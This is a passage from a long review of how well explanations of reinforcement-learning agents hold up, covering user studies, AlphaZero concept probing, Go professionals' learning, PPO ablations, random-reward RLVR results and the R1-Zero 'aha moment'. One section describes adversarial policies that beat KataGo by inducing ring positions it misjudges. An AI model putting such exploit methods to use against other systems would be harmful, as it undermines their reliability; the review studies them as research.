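| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would score 25% on average, and 400 independent guesses would usually score between 21% and 29%. The scores for the next action and the saliency map are both in that range.

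The reward forecast did better than chance mainly because of one goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people identified its goal 50.5% of the time, since it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time.

Participants who read descriptions of the agent's next action identified the survival goal correctly 46.5% of the time, but much of this success came from a prior belief that agents try to stay alive. They chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers across all goals. Someone guessing at random with the same preference would be right 36% of the time when the goal was survival, and less often when it was another goal.

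When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer about the agent's goal was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often said that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. People often read a story into the bright regions of a saliency map, and here their answers could be checked against the agents' actual goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network needs the same information for a goal as they would.

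Even the videos worked better for some goals than others. People were right 69.3% of the time about the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, but only 40.5% of the time about the agent that ate dots. They often mistook the second agent for the first. The two strategies overlap, so a short clip can fit both.

The study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell how much each explanation added to what people would have guessed from the game alone. This matters most for the videos, since watching any clip of the agent might have helped as much as watching one chosen for its similarity. Adding a group that saw randomly chosen clips would test this. Towers also helped develop the two methods that did best, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

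Participants answered only four questions per explanation, and some said they found the task or the explanations confusing. The main questions included no attention checks. The agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which could mislead a participant who had understood the explanation. The answer key is also based on the assumption that each agent pursued the reward it was trained on, and the CoinRun agents showed that this assumption can fail.

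### Feeling that one understands

People's confidence helped predict their accuracy only for the videos, and even there it was far from reliable. For descriptions of the next action, answers that people rated "very confident" were right 20.8% of the time. Across all the explanations, the best participant identified 9 of the 16 goals.

People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were no better a guide to their accuracy. They rated the description of the next action almost the same as the video, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the description. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it produced the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose between the description and the forecast by asking users which they understood better would have picked the one that produced lower accuracy on this task.

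One likely reason is that a simple sentence such as "The agent will move left" is easy to understand, even though readers can infer little from it about the agent's goal. Readers of the forecast have to know what a reward is and connect its pattern with a goal. People may be rating how easy an explanation is to read rather than how much they can infer from it.

The experts who tested *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also gave high ratings. CausalXRL uses recordings of an agent's games to estimate how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another. It adjusts for the other unit counts and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates of an effect have the same sign. One graph covers the agent's games as a whole, and others cover single moments.

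Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system on MicroRTS, a small war game. Their average ratings ranged from 3.75 to 4.63 out of 5 for the explanations and from 4.00 to 4.75 for trust. In a short prediction test, they answered all 8 questions correctly with the graphs and 4 of 8 without them. If the 16 answers were independent, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

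The comparison group could look back through the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered. The group with graphs could not look back, which makes its result somewhat more impressive. However, one question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph had an arrow for that kind of effect.

One expert's response shows why agreement is weak evidence. The expert was confused by two arrows indicating that heavy units reduce the number of ranged units and vice versa. After the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off, the expert found it clear and valid. But when the researchers applied a stricter threshold to the graph of the whole game, both arrows disappeared. The trade-off may still be real, since the two units compete for resources, but the expert accepted it without knowing how uncertain the estimate was.

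### When an explanation contains the missing fact

The clearest recent success involves teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied agents that each follow their own policy and see only nearby parts of a grid. In one task, several robots have to rescue victims and put out fires. Such a team is hard to follow by watching each robot separately, because some jobs need two robots and the order of the jobs varies.

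The program combines the robots' separate records into a diagram of which jobs came before which. If the records don't show the order of two jobs, the diagram leaves it unspecified. The program then answers questions about when the robots do a job, why they haven't done it, and what they do next. For example, it may report that two robots can do job C only after job A is complete, and that job B may also have to come first.

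In a study of the diagrams, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they used separate graphs for each robot. In a study of the written answers, 21 people did much better with them than with a baseline that merged explanations of the individual robots. The difference was more than two standard deviations on each of the three kinds of question.

Neither study included a group without explanations. The baseline also left out uncertain conditions, which the questions partly depended on. The result therefore shows that people can use an accurate statement about coordination when they need it, but not that explanations of agents help in general. The narrower finding is still less obvious than it sounds, given the failures with saliency maps.

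People's ratings again only partly matched their scores. They scored better with the written answers than with the baseline, and rated them higher on all seven scales. The diagrams had also clearly helped them, but they rated the diagrams significantly higher than the baseline only for completeness, even though they knew their scores before rating.

Across these results, an explanation helps when it supplies a fact that the question depends on and that the reader would not have guessed. Object maps helped when the agent preferred dots to a cherry, and reward bars helped people notice an agent's exaggerated aversion to harming friends. Videos of behaviour helped people recognise a goal because many moves can reveal a goal when a single move would fit several. A saliency map doesn't show whether the agent is approaching an object or avoiding it. A graph of effects is better suited than any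 of these to questions about what would happen if a unit or building were added, provided that its arrows are correct.

### Correct predictions without the right cause

Better predictions are still only indirect evidence that a reader understands the policy. In Anderson's study, the rule of attacking the weakest enemy correctly predicted one decision, although the agent made it by comparing totals of six expected rewards. A reader using this rule would predict that decision correctly but be wrong wherever the rule and the totals favored different actions.

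An explanation can also improve predictions by teaching people about the game rather than the agent. This is a particular concern for the StarCraft II graphs and CausalXRL, where some arrows reflect the game's rules, such as barracks producing soldiers. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs stand in for the policy's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

To measure how much of an explanation's benefit is specific to the agent, researchers could train a second agent that plays equally well in a different style. People would read an explanation of the first agent and then predict what each agent does. If the explanation improved both sets of predictions equally, it would have taught people about the game, whereas improvement only for the first agent would mean they had learned something about its policy, though not necessarily what causes its behavior.

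Even then, readers could mistake one cause for another, as with the lamp's colour and position. Boggess and colleagues generate their answers from recorded episodes, so a statement that one job must come first may only describe what usually happened. Suppose two robots always put out a fire before they rescue a victim. The fire may block their path, or it may be closer to where they start. To find out which, the researchers could leave the path clear, start the robots beside the victim and see which job they do first.

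## What experts learn from studying superhuman game-playing policies

Chess and Go professionals know far more about their games than the volunteers in those studies, and many train with programs that beat them. A player may learn only to copy a program's move, or may also learn why the move is good. A player who understands why can name a change to the position that would make the move bad. But the player's reason may not explain why the program chose the move, because the program could have used a cruder rule that fails in other positions.

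### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, a search procedure applies the network to possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents the chess concepts that people use. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as threats and king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves. They trained probes for each concept at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

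Many concepts were hard to read from the raw position or a network with random weights, but easy to read from the trained network. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

Like other probing results, these don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version that a probe may have found something that merely varies with the concept. They also explain why changing the position is a difficult test: one change can alter two concepts at once. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check. The probes also leave out the search, and the researchers could not explain most of the patterns that an automatic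 method found in the later layers.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described AlphaZero's development before he saw the other results. He studied games between versions saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. In his view, the earliest version misjudged the value of pieces, while the later ones differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. In the researchers' statistical model of the network's evaluations, piece values also gained weight before king safety did. This agreement is encouraging, but a chess teacher who had never seen AlphaZero might have guessed the same order, because beginners usually learn piece values first.

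Experts can also give good reasons for a preference that arose by chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. AlphaZero's network gave one of them, the Berlin Defence, a probability of about 90% in two of four training runs and less than 8% in the other two. An expert who saw only one of these networks could give sound chess reasons for its preference. But those reasons would also apply to the networks that preferred the other move, so they can't explain why a network chose one move over the other.

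### Looking for concepts that people lack

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero considers during its search. For each position, they compared the network's activity along the preferred line, z⁺, with its activity along a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a vector v that separates the two:

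minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it keeps most entries at zero. Suppose two units have activity (2, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 3) on the worse one. The vector (1, 0) meets the condition because it gives readings of 2 and 1, while (0, 1) fails because it gives 1 and 3. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

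They call each such vector a concept. The inequality shows that activity differs between the two lines, but it doesn't show that this difference made AlphaZero prefer one of them.

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then tested whether each concept was teachable. To do this, they found more positions that fit its vector, trained an early version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in some of them, and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

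The researchers next filtered the vectors for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. This filter tests only the vector, so a grandmaster might still find the idea familiar.

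In the teachability test's control, the early network was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but it also got better at random positions, so some of the benefit was general improvement at chess.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each player received puzzles from three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The players first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

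| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Every player improved, but the study had no control group that practised without studying AlphaZero's solutions, or that studied solutions to unrelated positions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second set could have been easier by chance. The player who started lowest also gained the most and the one who started highest gained the least, as often happens when luck affects the first score.

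Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that top players are less susceptible to this because they routinely look for such moves. But these players had missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, so they had good reason to distrust their first choice in the second round.

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with these rises and falls, and scores that change by whole puzzles, it would have to be at least about 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

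The players' comments show that they could follow AlphaZero's plans. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on one concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move. The grandmaster wrote that the move kept a knight off an important square, protected another square and prepared a later pawn advance.

These are good reasons for that move, but they don't identify what it has in common with the concept's other puzzles. The researchers describe the concept only broadly, saying it seems to involve using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims. Their graph of how the vector relates to known concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear what the puzzles have in common. Nobody can therefore check the grandmaster's explanation against a known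 meaning of the concept.

### Go after AlphaGo

There is much more data on what professionals learned in Go. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. A year later, a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports Ke's conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

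Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They limited the analysis to the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score each move:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

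If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49.5%, the player's move has a quality of 97.5, which is 100 minus the difference. Average quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games after fewer moves. Before 2016, the move that made a game new was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was 0.09 points worse.

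The timing suggests that AI caused the improvement, and a natural experiment supports this. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Korean players who had no access to Go programs while serving in the army. They didn't improve significantly, but players who had access did.

Players could have improved simply by copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals' moves match a program's, and suggests that people are copying and preserving the program's solutions. Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain all of the improvement.

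| Test | Expected if players only memorised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score only moves that differ from KataGo's choice | No improvement | Quality rose |
| Score moves 21 to 50, after nearly every game has become new | Little improvement | Quality rose |
| Score replies to an opponent who has just departed from KataGo's choice | Little improvement | Quality rose |
| Add 600,000 moves from AI games to the earlier record, then measure novelty again | Much of the rise in novelty disappears | The rise hardly changed |

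These results make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences from the start of the game. They are weaker evidence against copying smaller patterns, because a player can learn a sequence for one corner of the board and use it in a game that is new as a whole. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice could also have been copied, since it may be another program's first choice or KataGo's second. Players could also have learned useful rules of thumb, such as when to attack a corner early, without knowing why they work.

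*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals improved much more once they could run open-source programs and examine the programs' reasoning than when they could study only AlphaGo's moves. But running the programs also let them generate as many examples as they liked, so the larger gain may have come from more practice rather than better explanations.

### Groups that the programs misjudge

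In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Strong players have to judge which groups can survive, a skill called life and death. Someone who watched KataGo win ordinary games could reasonably say that it wins partly because it understands life and death.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger in time. The attack can work even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions before each move. Yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a person can easily handle these positions correctly.

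The explanation "it understands life and death" therefore holds in most games but not for some rings, much as the cart's colour rule held only at the usual junctions. It still helps predict ordinary games, but it would not have helped anyone foresee this weakness.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. Researchers then retrained the adversary, which won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. After the developer added more positions, another adversary won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. This adversary used bigger, oblong rings. The extra training made attacks harder, but KataGo had not learned a rule that covered every ring. A person who had studied only the earlier examples might fail in the same way.

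One of the researchers behind the original attack, a skilled Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. This is the best evidence here that an expert can learn something causal about a policy. The player had to set up the vulnerable position in new games, against opponents whose replies could vary, so a memorised list of moves would probably not have been enough. The wins show that the player knew which situations cause the programs to fail, though not what goes wrong inside their networks.

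### Testing whether an expert has learned a cause

One of the grandmaster puzzles suggests a better test than whether players match AlphaZero's move. In it, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and later sacrifices its queen. The sacrifice works because the pawn has moved; otherwise White would be losing. Researchers could show players two versions of such a position, differing only in the pawn, and ask whether to sacrifice the queen in each. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to make surprising sacrifices would get one version right and the other wrong. Researchers should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, and use pairs that look unlike the puzzles the players studied.

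The experiment would also need comparison groups that spend equal time on AlphaZero's solutions. One group could study puzzles from a single concept, with an explanation of the feature that makes the moves work. Another could study the same puzzles with a sham explanation, in which a strong player argues convincingly for a feature that doesn't matter. If both groups did equally well on new pairs, the players would have learned from the solutions rather than the explanation. A third group could study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the early network did, to measure general improvement.

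Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the grandmaster study. Suppose general practice would raise scores from 25% to 35%, while learning the concept would raise them to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 47% at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 260 test puzzles per group, even if all the answers were independent. If each player attempted about 13 test puzzles, as the grandmasters did, each group would need 20 players, so most would have to be below world-championship level.

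Before seeing the program's response, players should write down which single change to a position would make it choose a different move, and what that move would be. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would be a good way to study, but players would need a separate test afterwards. Equally strong players who had never studied the program should answer the same questions for comparison.

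Some test positions should be ones where the program plays badly, such as the rings in Go. On ordinary positions, an expert can predict a strong program's move just by finding the best one. That fails where the program makes a mistake, and only someone who has learned how the program differs from good play will predict its move correctly.

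## Explaining why training produced a good policy

The chess and Go players were trying to understand finished policies. Researchers who train policies also have to explain why their method worked, and they tend to credit the component they invented. Hindsight bias can make that component seem more important once they know the run succeeded.

A single successful run can't show why training worked, because it includes all the components together. Suppose the cart's engineers adopt a new learning rule and also start correcting the brightness of the camera images, and the share of correct turns rises from 70% to 90%. The cause could be the rule, the correction, their combination or a lucky random seed. An ablation of a training method removes one component and trains again from the start, preferably with several seeds. If the cart reaches 72% with only the new rule and 88% with only the correction,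 the correction accounts for most of the improvement.

Reinforcement learning can't run without a reward, so researchers can't remove the reward to test its effect. They can replace it with a placebo reward, most simply a coin toss, which has the same form as the real one but carries no information about which actions were good. Like a null model, a placebo reward shows how much of the result appears without the supposed cause.

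### PPO and its clipped objective

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improve a policy through many small updates. Each update relies on experience from the previous version of the policy, so it is trustworthy only if the new version acts much like the old one. TRPO limits a measure of distance between the two versions' action probabilities. PPO uses a cheaper method called clipping, based on the ratio ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). It maximises the average of

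min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a good action had a probability of 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it above 0.6 doesn't improve the objective any further.

PPO earned more reward than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. The original PPO paper barely mentioned these changes or left them out. The researchers trained agents with all 16 on-off combinations of four of the changes, using five seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each combination.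 Reward scaling, lowering the learning rate and the method of initialising the network's weights all had a clear effect.

They then ran each algorithm with and without these code-level details. The table covers three tasks in which a simulated body has to walk or hop, and each entry is the average reward of at least 80 agents.

| Training method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
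| TRPO with code-level details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code-level details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code-level details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with code-level details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison was between plain TRPO and PPO with the details, which differ in both the algorithm and the details. On Walker2d, PPO with the details scores 501 points higher. Switching to PPO first loses 56 points, and adding the details then gains 557. In the opposite order, the details gain 259 and the switch gains 242. The effect of each change depends on the order, so neither has a fixed share of the credit. Averaged over both orders, the details account for about 81% of PPO's advantage on Walker2d and 84% on Hopper. On Humanoid they account for more than all of it, since TRPO with the details beats PPO with the details.

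The run without clipping isolates the effect of clipping less well, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of implementation details for it but gave PPO the standard set. Even with that advantage, it scored clearly lower than PPO on Walker2d, so clipping may help there.

Clipping also failed to keep the ratio ρ within its limits. At the start of each update, the two versions of the policy are identical and ρ is 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, and a large step can push ρ past the limits. The average distance between successive policies stayed small, but how it changed over training depended on the code-level details.

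The claim that PPO, as people actually run it, outperforms the original TRPO survives on these three tasks. Clipping explains little of the difference.

### Random rewards that improve mathematics scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The usual explanation for the resulting gains is that the model learns to reason from this feedback. A common algorithm, GRPO, turns the rewards r into advantages by comparing the answers in a group:

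A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a coin toss determines the reward instead, the same calculation assigns positive advantages at random.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The table gives earlier results from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the paper's authors. The figures for random and correct rewards are lower there, but the pattern is the same.

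| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 21.4 |
| A wrong answer | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 19.8 |
| A random draw | 15.8 |

These rewards often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, adds that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Most of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 therefore didn't require correct feedback, but the placebo result doesn't show what caused the improvement.

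Part of the gain from training may only make up for a starting score lowered by an unsuitable prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen model solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% when given only the question, an 18-point gain without any training. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt improved the score by 19.4% over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers with official or standardised results, and the first discrepancy they list is in *Spurious Rewards*.

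Shao and colleagues proposed that training amplified something Qwen already did well. Qwen wrote Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions before training and in more than 90% afterwards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, reports a useful check on this explanation. Two models that were bad at reasoning in code performed better when trained with a reward that discouraged Python.

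Random rewards don't favor code, so the explanation also needs a mechanism. Shao and colleagues suggested clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. Random rewards raise and lower a word's probability equally often, so their effects should cancel. But clipping blocks further increases above an upper limit while still allowing decreases. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, and random rewards then tend to lower it. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. Over many updates, the model's most likely choices could become even more likely.

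Two groups tested training with clipping turned off and got different results. According to the blog summary, turning it off eliminated the reliable gain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words in their runs, and they calculated that the rest of the update was about 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because large random pushes mostly cancel while a small bias can accumulate. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and treats the question as open.

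**Leaked test questions.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after Qwen was trained, Qwen's rate was zero. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems, so random rewards might only have made it better at recalling their answers.

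To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This is good evidence that the MATH-500 result doesn't generalise, but weaker evidence that leaked questions caused it, because the new problems are also of a different type. Writing code-like solutions may help more with word problems than with long sums.

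Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall inside the network. Copying activity from the trained Qwen model into the original restored the improved answers when the activity came from layers up to 20, but much less when it came from layer 21 onwards. Scaling the activity of certain units raised or lowered performance on the leaked benchmarks. Llama showed no comparable pattern. However, a question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that Qwen newly solved by writing code would also count, so the experiments are stronger evidence of where the change occurred than of whether it was memory.

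Yan and colleagues also found that Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and that it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting or existing abilities, since Qwen had not memorised those questions.

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that might be rewarded by accident. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 12 correct answers out of 16, that is 3. But correct rewards would provide a useful signal of n(G − n)/G too, so the expected loss is always the entire signal. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

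Their experiments are more informative. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before a run without clipping collapsed, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take this as evidence against the leak explanation, but they say both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

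### New evidence from partly trained models

The newest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses synthetic arithmetic problems to avoid leaked answers. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and a later one that had also begun training on a more selective mixture of text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, running every combination 16 times.

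| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, the checkpoints were trained on the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. The gain also depends on the model being trained.

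The best scores are easy to overrate because picking the best of 16 runs requires the correct answers, which training with random rewards is supposed to avoid using. In the second row, nearly all of the average gain came from the run that reached 80%, and the other 15 runs improved by only about 0.4 points on average. The last row is stronger evidence because its average doesn't depend on one run.

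Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one run raised another OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction may have prompted a useful way of answering, which random rewards sometimes reinforced. The researchers acknowledge that this could be as superficial as choosing words more reliably.

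In the same experiments, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points at the end of pre-training, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. At the later checkpoint, four of eight runs accounted for the average gain of 26.8 points from ordinary training with random rewards. Across twelve checkpoints from this second stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. A placebo result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for nearby checkpoints.

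Other papers also found limits to how much bad feedback models tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy drops severely when all the labels are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that tolerance for wrong labels varied across seven model-subject pairings.

The original account of RLVR still partly holds. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5-Math model is poor evidence that correct feedback taught it to reason, since random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain. But on new problems, correct rewards clearly do teach models something. In Wu's arithmetic test, Qwen trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and modest training, and Interconnects argues that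 reinforcement learning on a much larger scale can teach new behaviour. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies use several model families and include a spurious reward as a control.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it stopped more often to reconsider its work. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) summarises DeepSeek's interpretation that the model had developed reflection and self-correction on its own, and that these improved its reasoning. One transcript included the phrase "aha moment", which became the name for the phenomenon.

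The simplest control is to read what the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and searched its answers for reflection, using both keywords and another language model. They found a fair amount, including one answer in which the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, so training amplified a behavior the base model already had.

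The growing length of the answers is also weak evidence of deeper thought. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length, so it penalises long wrong answers less per word. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each word receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-word answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-word answer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

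Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both the original and the corrected algorithm. At first, answers grew longer under both as rewards rose. Under the original, they kept growing after the rewards had nearly levelled off. The correction prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The formula therefore caused some of the growth in length, although some accompanied real improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers was due to the bias, because they didn't retrain that much larger model.

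The same problem affected software for PPO. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did. As in the comparison with TRPO, a coding detail could produce behaviour that people attributed to the method.

The remaining claim is that reflection improves the answers. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. That alone doesn't show that reflection is useless, since a model may reflect more often on hard questions.

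*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the claim easier to test by comparing answers to the same question. It counts an "aha moment" only if earlier checkpoints consistently failed the question and rarely changed approach, and if answers with a change of approach are now correct more often than answers overall. For example, a checkpoint might solve a question in 30% of all attempts but 45% of those where it changes approach. This would still be only an association, because whatever led to the change might also have led to the right answer. *AhaPro*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, cites recent studies in which such changes did not necessarily help and some apparent self-checking was only decorative. To test whether a particular "wait" matters, researchers could cut the transcript just before it, have the model continue with and without reconsidering, and compare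 how often it reaches the correct answer.
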